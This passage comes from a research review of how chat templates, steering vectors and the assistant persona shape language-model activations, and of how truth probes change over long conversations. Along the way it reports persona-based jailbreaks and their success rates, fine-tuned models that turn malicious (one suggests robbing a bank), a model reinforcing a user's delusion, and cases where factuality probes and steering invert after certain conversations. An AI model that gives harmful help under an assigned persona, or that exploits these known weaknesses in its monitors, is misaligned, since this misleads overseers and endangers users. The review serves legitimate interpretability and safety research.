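| Gemma 2 9B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Without the template, adding the direction raised every model's disclaimer rate to at least its rate with the template. The near-exact matches in Llama and Gemma mean little by themselves, since a different steering strength would have given a different rate. More importantly, a direction computed with the template on still produces disclaimers with it off.

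Maczan goes further and writes that the template acts inside the model like the addition of a fixed vector. The experiment does not establish this, because a vector can produce the same behavior as the template through a different mechanism. One could check this by measuring whether switching on the template moves the activations along the disclaimer direction, and whether undoing that movement removes the extra disclaimers. Maczan acknowledges that the study does not trace how the template produces them.

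There is also evidence that the template does more than add the disclaimer direction. The directions for disclaimers and experiential talk have low but positive cosine similarities (0.17 to 0.44 in the three models), perhaps because the model talks about itself in both cases. Adding the disclaimer direction should therefore move the activations slightly toward experiential talk, but the template nearly eliminates such talk. Subtracting the disclaimer direction also left experiential talk mostly unchanged. Maczan reasonably concludes that the two are separate "buttons" and not opposite ends of one slider.

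As a control, Maczan steered with a random vector of the same length. It had little effect in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen it lowered the disclaimer rate by 25 points, which Maczan could not explain. Subtracting the real direction lowered Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so the 10-point drop is no evidence that this direction affects disclaimers more than a random one would. The 30-point rise after adding the direction is stronger evidence, because the random vector lowered the rate. Testing many random vectors would show whether the one Maczan used was unusual.

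The samples may also have been small. All six steered rates with the template are multiples of 0.05, which suggests that each came from about 20 replies. With so few replies, a change of 10 points could easily be due to chance.

Steering toward experiential talk worked in Llama and Gemma but failed in Qwen, which produced too little such talk for Maczan to estimate a clean direction.

### Before the behavior or after it

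The disclaimer direction came from replies in which the model was already disclaiming. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text that already shows a behavior is a good source for a steering vector. The experiments used the same three chat models and twenty targets. Eleven were things to mention, such as cats or coffee, and seven were styles, such as using many emojis. The other two were refusing and giving readable but wrong answers.

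For each target, the researchers collected activations from a prompt asking for the behavior, from the same prompt followed by a suitable answer, and from the answer alone. They used either the activations at the last token or the average over all tokens. The table shows how often steering with the resulting vectors succeeded, averaged over the models and the four kinds of target.

| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
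|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Prompt and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

So the best source for an emoji vector was typically a text with no emojis, read just before the model would have started using them. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering depends more on what the model is about to do than on what the text already contains.

A further test used sixteen tasks in which the model had to map one word to another, such as "big" to its antonym, "small". Once "small" has appeared, the model has finished finding the antonym. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than vectors averaged over text that included the answer.

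A style is different because the model must maintain it throughout the answer, which may explain why averaging over a prompt and its answer worked fairly well. Removing the part of the averaged vectors that lay along a direction read just before the behavior lowered the success rate from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen, and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama.

Ye and colleagues note that Runjin Chen and co-authors reached a different conclusion about source texts in a 2025 study of persona vectors. The two results may be compatible, because Chen's study covered a few character traits, which, like styles, usually last through an answer. The emotion vectors from finished stories also steered Claude's choices, although averaging over finished text gave the weakest vectors here.

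Activations read just before an answer contain information about the chat format, the question and the first words of the answer, as well as the target. To remove it, the researchers ran the same final question and opening words without the earlier instruction and examples, and subtracted the result:

source activation = h(full prompt) − h(final part only)

The two activations were similar, with average cosines of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Much of the original activation therefore had little to do with the target. Subtracting the shared part worked better than the usual contrast with examples that lack the behavior. For averaged vectors, it raised the success rate from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen, and from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama. The same kind of matched subtraction could give a direction for a concept without the chat format mixed in.

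These success rates are the best from many combinations of layer and strength, so choosing one combination in advance would probably give worse results. But when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another, vectors read just before the answer still worked better than those averaged over answers alone.

### Four tokens in one header

The assistant header in a chat template has several tokens, so "just before the answer" could refer to more than one position. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) compared the last four tokens of the prompt in Llama 3.1 8B. Their 512 concepts included fears, moods, fields of expertise, love of particular places, and personas. To find the vector for a fear of marriage, for example, they compared prompts with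 and without an instruction to play someone who has this fear.

The table shows the share of concepts for which steering succeeded.

| Concept | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| Love of places | 76.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% | 33.4% |
| Expertise | 36.3% | 13.5% | 54.7% | 33.9% |
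| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% |
| Average | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% |

With the same weights, prompts and method of computing the vector, whether most fears appear steerable depends on which token is read. At the closing marker, almost every mood can be steered and almost no fear can, so a researcher who read only that token might conclude that the model has no direction for most fears. Reading two tokens earlier would reverse that conclusion.

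These four tokens are identical in every prompt, so any information they carry about a fear must have reached them through attention to the earlier instruction. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction. This raised the average success rate to 78.2%, well above the rate for the best single token.

Diffusion language models allow a wider choice of token positions. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) considers template tokens both before and after the user's prompt. The earlier tokens can be useful because their activations can depend on the prompt that follows, unlike in most language models.

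### Vectors from other kinds of text

A vector's effect may also depend on the genre of text it came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares character-trait vectors taken from descriptions, dialogue and narration. The table gives their average steering effects in Apertus-8B, an open model.

| Source of the vector | Tested on description | Tested on dialogue | Tested on narration |
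|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogue | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

Each vector had a positive effect on every kind of text, and vectors from the text's own genre had the largest effect. On dialogue, the narration vectors had about 60% of the dialogue vectors' effect, while on narration, the dialogue vectors had only a quarter of the narration vectors' effect. In all nine cases, the standard deviation across prompts was larger than the average effect, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

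Vectors from ordinary web pages can work in chat too, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

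d_j = average of (h_fine-tuned,j − h_original,j)

They then added a multiple of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary chat prompts. The replies resembled the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts were unrelated to that data. When one model, trained to express a love of cats, was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee".

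An AI agent given these results and five exchanges with the models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

The difference transfers well from web text to chat because narrow fine-tuning shifts the activations in a similar way on almost any text. This shift is more like the offset in the toy example than a direction that separates examples of a concept. Minder, Dumas and their co-authors think the shift is a form of overfitting, because mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed it.

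Broad fine-tuning, the kind that produces chat models, left little or no such trace, so researchers cannot assume that a difference measured on the first few words of web pages will show what post-training changed.

### Earlier tests across prompts

Before these studies, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined whether steering vectors work outside the prompts they came from in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They extracted vectors from multiple-choice questions on 40 topics, then tested them again after adding instructions to encourage or discourage the target behavior in the system or user message. They kept the chat template on throughout. The vectors' effects before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.891 in a Llama 2 chat model and 0.694 in a Qwen 1.5 one.

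Vectors for several concepts still failed to transfer. Overall, vectors tended to transfer better between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly, although this relationship was weak. Switching the template on or off changes a model's behavior considerably. If the relationship also holds for this change, some vectors should transfer less well across it than the disclaimer direction did.

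*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites this work for the claim that generalization to new or reworded prompts "is often poor". That is more negative than the original conclusion that the vectors often generalize well but are brittle for some concepts.

Even on unchanged prompts, steering often moved individual answers away from the intended behavior, and for some topics this happened with nearly half of the answers. The effect could also depend on whether the desired answer was labeled A or B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the data used to compute the vectors.

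*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. In a Llama 2 chat model, all seven types worked about equally well on average, and all moved roughly a third of the answers the wrong way. But the cosine similarities between vectors for the same behavior ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. So, as with truth probes, a low cosine similarity between a vector from raw text and one from chat would not prove that either fails in the other format.

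Other steering methods have similar problems. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three of them on up to 36 models and found that many did not improve, so results from Maczan's three models may not hold for others.

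## How models represent the assistant persona

Maczan found that chat models describe themselves as language models more often with the chat template than without it. This may be because the template indicates that the assistant speaks next, and the model then writes as that character. Post-training would have shaped the assistant largely out of people and fictional characters in the pretraining data. If so, framing text as an assistant conversation selects a persona, and the model can keep using concepts it already had.

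*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this account and credits many earlier writers with the idea. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum thread, a base model has to represent some of what the speaker believes and wants. Post-training then refines its model of one particular speaker, the assistant. The account also predicts that training the assistant to give a certain reply will make it more like the sort of character who would give that reply. This could explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes also express a wish to harm people. It could also explain why this side effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a programmer who adds security holes on request need not be malicious.

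Some of their other evidence is weaker. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology", which they take as a sign that the model draws on human characters. But people often use these phrases when they write about nutrition, so a model could learn them without representing any character. Measuring activations is a better test. If the account is right, the directions that represent character traits in stories and web pages should also be active during the assistant's turns and affect its behavior.

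### An axis from 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where the assistant sits among the characters that Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B can play. They used another model to help list 275 roles, including consultants, bards, ghosts and a hive. For each role, they combined five system prompts with the same 240 questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, to get 1,200 replies. A judge model classified each reply by whether the chat model fully played the role, played it while still calling itself an AI, or did not play it.

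The team then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens in the suitable replies. They made separate vectors for full and partial role-play when a role had at least ten replies of that kind, which gave each model 377 to 463 role vectors. For the default Assistant, they used the same questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself". Because all the replies came from chats, the method compares characters within the chat format but doesn't compare chat with raw text.

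The first principal component of the role vectors ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions on it were very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant was 3% of the roles' range away from the consultants' end. On the next nine components, it was 27% to 50% of the range away from the nearest end.

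Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis more directly, as a difference between averages:

assistant axis = (average for the default Assistant) − (average of the fully role-played vectors)

At the middle layer of each model, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. That component therefore accounts for at least half of the axis's squared length (0.71² ≈ 0.50), even though the component describes how the other roles differ from one another. Persona is only part of what the activations contain, since the components of the role vectors explained 19% to 34% of the variance on ordinary chatbot replies.

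Steering along the axis changed which character the models played. When asked to act as a debugger and then asked for its name, Qwen gave its own name and its maker's. With some steering away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering in that direction made the models write in a mystical, theatrical style. Steering toward the Assistant made them more resistant to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without steering.

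### The same axis in base models

If the assistant persona comes from characters in the pretraining data, the axis should also be meaningful in a base model. Lu and colleagues tested this in two ways.

They first ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the replies that the chat version had written, and recomputed the role vectors. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's. Since the replies were the same, post-training seems to have changed little about how the network distinguishes a bard's words from a consultant's. However, the base model only read these replies, which differ in style and subject between characters. The test doesn't show that the base model would arrange characters this way in its own writing, or that it represented the assistant as a distinct character.

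In the second test, researchers took the axis from chat models and added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models continued openings such as "My job is to", with 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering toward the Assistant led the models to describe more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. It also made completions of "I would describe myself as" mention being friendly, kind or helpful more often.

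Here, a vector from chat replies has a related effect on raw text in a model without post-training, whereas most studies examine transfer in the opposite direction. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters and that post-training added associations such as being an AI. Marks and colleagues write that the same axis exists in base models. There is less evidence for this claim, because nobody extracted an axis from a base model's own writing, and such an axis might point in a different direction.

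### Conversations that move a model along the axis

To find out when models leave the default persona, Lu and colleagues had three chat models converse for up to 15 turns with other models playing users. All three stayed close to the Assistant's usual range when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness.

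The researchers could predict a reply's position on the axis fairly well from the user's latest message alone (R² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is a perfect prediction), but could hardly predict how far it had moved since the previous reply (R² of 0.10). A simpler explanation may be that the axis partly measures the subject of the conversation. A sensible reply to a grieving user would differ in tone and vocabulary from advice about a spreadsheet even if the persona stayed the same.

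Another experiment suggests that persona also affects how often a model gives harmful answers. The researchers gave Qwen a role, let it answer an unrelated question, and then asked it for something harmful. The further its first reply was from the Assistant on the axis, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. But the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis can therefore indicate that a model has left its usual persona without identifying the new one.

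Lu and colleagues also tried to keep models from leaving it. Their method, activation capping, sets a floor τ for the projection of an activation h on the axis v, which has length 1 here:

new h = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5 and the projection is 2, the formula adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 would stay the same. The researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of the projections they collected, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They applied the floor at eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

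Capping reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI. With capping, it answered more cautiously and stopped encouraging the delusion. The team chose the layers and the floor by comparing many settings on the same kinds of tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new jailbreaks. The four tests also don't measure fiction or role-play, where keeping the model close to the Assistant seems most likely to do harm.

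### A toxic character from pretraining documents

The axis describes how far the model is from its default persona. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a specific character that takes the Assistant's place. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad answers in a single field, such as car maintenance, and the resulting models gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

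To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on pretraining documents. They ran it on the chat models' activations for 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activations had increased most. They then steered with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the misbehavior.

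The strongest of these, called the toxic persona feature, responds mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. In real chatbot conversations, three of them activate most strongly when someone instructs the model to be a sarcastic assistant.

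This is good evidence of transfer because the researchers interpreted the features using documents but observed their effect in conversations. They chose the features for their effect on misbehavior, so that effect is expected, but the selection did not favor features that respond to unpleasant characters in books. If the chat model had used unrelated directions for its bad behavior, the passages that activate these features would probably have had no clear connection to such characters.

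The toxic persona feature only partly explains how the fine-tuned models behaved. Adding it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, even though the fine-tuning data consisted of errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behavior in any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature did, however, serve as a sensitive warning sign. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, its activation rose once 5% of the data was bad, while the score on their test of misbehavior was still zero.

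### Character traits and task preferences

In 2025, Runjin Chen and co-authors developed a more general method for finding character traits in a model's activations. They gave a chat model system prompts that encouraged a trait and others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activations on the discouraged replies from the average on the encouraged ones. They called the differences persona vectors and computed them for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data and system prompts both shift the model along these vectors, and adding a vector to the activations causes the matching behavior. The "evil" vector breaks down into SAE features for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which also fire on pretraining text about those topics.

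Chen's experiments used vectors from a chat model, so they did not establish whether a base model's vectors would work after post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tested this with vectors taken from OLMo-3 at many points during pretraining. Even the early vectors steered the final chat model in its own chat format. The paper concludes that the same direction persists throughout post-training, which is a little too strong, because an old direction can keep some effect after the model's own direction has shifted. Still, these vectors transferred to the chat model, while the base-model refusal directions mostly did not. One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many characters with recognizable traits but few chatbot-like refusals.

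Preferences can also be used to test whether a representation belongs to the assistant or to whichever character is speaking. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* used the chat model Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks to calculate a preference score for each of 10,000 tasks. It then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations at the marker that opens the model's turn. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the model's preferences.

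The next experiment gave the model other characters through the system prompt and measured each character's preferences separately. The table shows how well the probe, trained only on the default persona, predicted those preferences.

| Character | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Aesthete who hates mathematics | 0.73 |
| Villain | 0.38 |
| Sadist | −0.16 |

The high correlations may partly reflect preferences that the characters share with the default Assistant. Shared preferences are probably not the whole explanation, because the probe also worked with prompts that gave the model a new like or dislike, such as a hatred of cheese. The preferences under these prompts hardly correlated with the default ones (0.11), but the probe still predicted them at 0.63.

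A probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of 0.68, so those preferences were also readable. The default probe must have used a direction that works for the Assistant and similar characters but not for the sadist. Training on several characters helped, even with the same total number of tasks. The average correlation on other characters rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. So the model seems to reuse part of its representation of preference across characters, and a probe trained only on the Assistant can miss some of the shared part.

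The study also trained a separate probe on the base model. On topics left out of training, its predictions correlated with the chat model's preferences at 0.63. The chat model's own probe reached 0.82, and a probe that used only a general-purpose summary of the text reached 0.35. The information is therefore partly present before post-training. But the base model's probe read the last token of the prompt rather than a turn marker, and without a transfer test we can't tell whether the two models' probes use the same direction.

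### What may be specific to the assistant

A chat model can reuse inherited features and still have some that belong only to the assistant. The chat-only features that crosscoders find are candidates, although Marks and colleagues say these make up less than 1% of the features in the work by Minder and co-authors. Marks and colleagues also warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, reuse would be easier to notice, and the evidence would favor their account more than it should.

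Models' behavior outside the assistant's turns gives mixed evidence on whether the assistant persona is limited to those turns. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a user's message that reported a coin flip. Heads meant the assistant would solve a probability problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, the base model gave both outcomes about equal probability. Post-training had therefore shifted the model's predictions for the user's turn toward the assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues suggest that the assistant's traits may leak into the words of other characters.

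The most detailed evidence for an assistant-specific core comes from *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026). The study compared SAE features in the small chat model Gemma-3-4B-IT when the model answered as the default Assistant, when it played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog, and when it wrote a story. The researchers looked at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". They removed features that were rare, fired equally in every setting, or depended on the exact wording of the instructions, and then steered the model with the rest.

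Of the 529 features that remained at three layers, 15 made other speakers behave more like the Assistant. One of these, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, fired in at least 99.5% of the samples for the Assistant and for every character, including a dog. Another, for being a language model made by Google, fired in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the character. The features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost inactive in stories, except for one at the earliest layer. Random directions of similar strength never produced Assistant-like behavior. The main findings also held in Llama 3.1 8B.

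Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character is the Assistant with additions, while a character in a story is something else. Their design supports the claim about role-play better than the claim about stories. In the Assistant and role-play samples, a user expresses an emotion and the model replies, but in the story samples, the user only asks for a story, so a feature for comforting the user is less relevant. The apparent Assistant core may therefore consist partly of features for any speaker who answers another person directly. Stories in which a character answers an upset friend would be a fairer comparison. The study also didn't test a base model, so it can't show whether post-training created these features or applied existing ones to the Assistant.

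They also found two features that separate immersed storytelling from the Assistant's usual detached style. One fired in 8% of the Assistant's samples but in over 90% of each character's samples and in all the stories that users requested. The other sometimes fired in the Assistant's replies to upset users, most often when the user was stressed (23%). When it did, the reply could become theatrical. This fits the finding that emotional conversations move models along the assistant axis, and suggests that the movement may come partly from storytelling features.

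### Other roles and other languages

The assistant axis depends on the characters in the comparison. If researchers subtract an average that includes many ghosts, bards and hermits, the axis will partly measure how businesslike a reply is, and an accountant will look much like the Assistant. Subtracting an average over accountants and lawyers might give an axis that reflects more of what is specific to being an AI. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their list of characters is probably incomplete. They got a similar main direction from 240 character traits, with calm and conscientious at one end and flippant and bitter at the other. This is some reassurance, although they used the same model to write both lists.

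In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) recomputed the axis for Qwen3-32B with only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Its cosine similarity with the published axis was 0.964, about the same as between two of their own runs (0.969). The axis is therefore easy to reproduce. However, 30 roles drawn at random from a list have roughly the same average as the whole list, so this result doesn't show whether different kinds of roles would give the same axis.

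They then translated the prompts and questions into 30 other languages and computed an axis in each one. The cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The axes from two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation is unlikely to explain the low value. Similarity to the English axis was higher for languages with a larger share of web pages (correlation 0.774). We would expect this if the model builds its assistant from the text it has read, but less post-training in some languages could have the same effect. The machine translations, which nobody checked by hand, may also account for part of the difference.

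Yoo and colleagues tested a persona-based jailbreak in nine languages while steering the model away from the Assistant. Each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. The English axis therefore still works fairly well for steering in other languages, but the floor that Lu and colleagues set for capping does not. The model's average default reply was above that floor in English and below it in all 30 other languages. A developer who used the same floor in every language would change the model's ordinary replies in most of them, including replies that had nothing wrong with them.

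## How representations shift as a conversation goes on

Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations can move a chat model away from its usual place on the assistant axis. The directions for other concepts, such as truth, might also change meaning after many messages. This matters for monitors because they have to work throughout a conversation.

In January 2026, Andrew Lampinen and co-authors at Google DeepMind published a direct test of whether the same question and answer produce different activations when they appear later in a conversation. Working mainly with the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, they asked the same questions in an empty chat and after various conversations. They kept the weights, the chat template and the type of token whose activations they read the same, so any difference had to come from the earlier messages.

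### The margin score

The team used yes/no questions with equal numbers of each answer, so a probe could not succeed just by distinguishing the word "Yes" from the word "No". They added each question as a user message, followed by either the correct or the wrong answer as the model's reply, and read the activations at the answer. A linear probe trained on general facts then gave each answer a factuality score, s. The margin compares the two answers to each question:

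margin = average over questions of [s(correct answer) − s(wrong answer)]

The margin is positive when correct answers score higher on average and negative when wrong answers do. The made-up example below has two questions: "Is the sun larger than the Earth?" (yes) and "Do blocked chakras cause illness?" (no). Chakras are energy centers in the body according to some Indian traditions.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
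|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, empty chat | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Chakras, empty chat | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Sun, after a conversation | 3 | −3 | 6 |
| Chakras, after a conversation | −3 | 1 | −4 |

The margin falls from 5 to 1 but is still positive, even though the scores for the chakra question have reversed. This is why it helps to calculate the margin separately for general questions and for questions about the conversation's topic, as the team did.

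The subtraction also cancels any offset that affects both answers equally, so a negative margin corresponds to the inverted probe in the toy example.

### Opposite day

In the simplest experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The prewritten replies follow this instruction, for example by placing all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. After a few turns, the factuality scores reversed, and so did the scores from a similar probe for ethics.

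This reversal is not very surprising, because in an empty chat the true answer is also the one the model is expected to give, so a probe trained there could learn to detect either truth or the expected answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this problem "perfect aliasing". It demonstrates the problem with a game in which Gemma 2 9B learned to report a secret 0 or 1 truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, close to a perfect inversion. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000, so the true value was still readable. However, the second probe had about twice as much training data, and it may have been reading a copy of the secret value, which was stated in the prompt.

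Lampinen's team took a similar precaution. They trained another probe on general questions from both empty chats and opposite-day chats, with labels based on the real answers. This probe had to rely on something that stayed the same when the model gave false answers on request. The team used it for the main experiments.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The more robust probe still reversed in longer conversations, such as one where the model discusses its own consciousness and another where it goes along with a user's ideas about chakras. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the conversation's topic, while the scores for general facts mostly kept their order. A probe trained only in empty chats gave similar results.

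The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | Empty chat | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

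After discussing chakras, the model got every chakra question wrong but still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, so the long conversation did not simply confuse it. The consciousness figures are less precise than they look, because they are consistent with a set of only 22 questions. In the conversation about consciousness, the scores of all answers also shifted somewhat toward the non-factual side, so they were offset as well as inverted.

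Another language model had written the replies in most of these conversations, so they might have been unnatural for Gemma. To check this, the team reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies. The scores reversed in a similar way, so scripted replies seem to be an adequate substitute here.

The changes could also reverse quickly. The team scripted an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. After a few turns, the factuality scores swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. The team also added an exchange to the chakras conversation. In it, the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation, and the model criticizes its earlier replies. This moved the scores on chakra questions much of the way back toward the correct answers. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin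 on general-fact questions, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

### A story compared with a conversation

The researchers also gave the model stories on related themes. In these chats, the user asks for a story, the model replies with one, and the user then asks the test questions. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the factuality scores. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did, even though the fictional model was also named Gemma.

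The team concludes that the scores change more when a conversation shows the model holding a view than when the model has clearly been writing fiction. This comparison changes the model's role within the chat, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the chat template, because both the stories and the conversations used it. Other differences could matter too, since a story is one long reply, while in a conversation the model can state its view repeatedly. The comparison also included only two stories.

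The emotion vectors, by contrast, track a character's emotions while the Assistant tells a story. But Lampinen's team asked their questions after the story had ended, so the model may represent a character's situation while writing about it without carrying the fiction into its later answers.

Text can shift truth scores even when it isn't a conversation. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that preceding sentences affected a statement's score even when they had no bearing on its truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the truth direction turns when a prompt includes background information. In four chat models, they subtracted the activations before a false completion from those before a true one, then measured the angle between the vectors they got with and without the context. The two vectors were nearly at right angles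 in early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. In three of the models, the angle for contradictory context grew again in later layers.

This fits the contrast between chakras and general facts, because a conversation that endorses false claims is a kind of contradictory context. But Ying and colleagues showed that a larger angle does not by itself mean that an old probe fails, and Adarsh and colleagues did not measure whether a fixed probe reversed.

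### Model size, other methods and steering

The reversals were clear in Gemma 3 27B and somewhat weaker in the 12B version. The 4B version showed little reliable change. This may be because small models are worse at using a long context, so it doesn't mean their probes are safer. In the 27B model, the results were similar across layers from the point where factuality became readable, around layers 24 to 26.

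The team only partly replicated the results in Qwen3 14B. The model's factuality and ethics scores reversed on opposite day, though less clearly. But even in an empty chat, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, about the same as guessing, so there was no reliable baseline for the longer conversations.

The researchers also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and co-authors introduced in 2022. It uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent, opposite scores to "yes" and "no" answers to the same question. Of 100 runs, the researchers kept the 70 that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy in an empty chat. After a conversation, their directions often did worse than chance on questions about its topic, and in many cases on general facts too. This made the method less reliable than the labeled probes.

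The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers found a direction at the token before the answer that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes". In an empty chat, adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model say "No" more often to questions about chakras. In the consciousness conversation, it had roughly its original effect. So a steering vector that works in one long conversation may still fail in another.

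This doesn't show that the factuality direction controls the model's answers, because the steering direction came from a different position. Lampinen's team also acknowledges that they tested few conversations, since each needs its own questions, and that they did not find the mechanism behind the changes. Asking the test question might also affect the role the model plays.

### Other concepts across turns

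Probes for concepts other than truth can also fail later in a chat. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested a probe for whether a user has given enough information to answer a question. When trained on single messages, the probe classified the information as sufficient one to two turns too early in 74% to 98% of longer conversations. New probes trained on activations from individual turns reached AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935.

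The early signals could come from a rise in the average score as a conversation gets longer. The success of the new probes is also hard to interpret, because a simple classifier given only the words in the user's messages reached 0.91. The new probes may have relied largely on wording and the number of turns.

Other directions seem more stable. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) tracked four persona attributes over conversations and found no consistent change from turn to turn. In one Llama model, the difference between turns 1 and 15 was 0.053, slightly above the study's stability limit of 0.05. A conversation's length alone may therefore matter less than its content.

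### Changed beliefs

One explanation for the reversals is that a conversation changes what the model believes. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers argued with leading chat models about claims the models had firmly rejected. They found ways to get every model to accept the claim or suspend judgment, typically within 3 to 8 turns. But they measured only what the models wrote, and a model can write something its activations still represent as false.

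The scripted argument is evidence against a lasting change in belief, because the scores followed whichever side the model was playing. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) provide further evidence in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, with false statements the person would have rejected.

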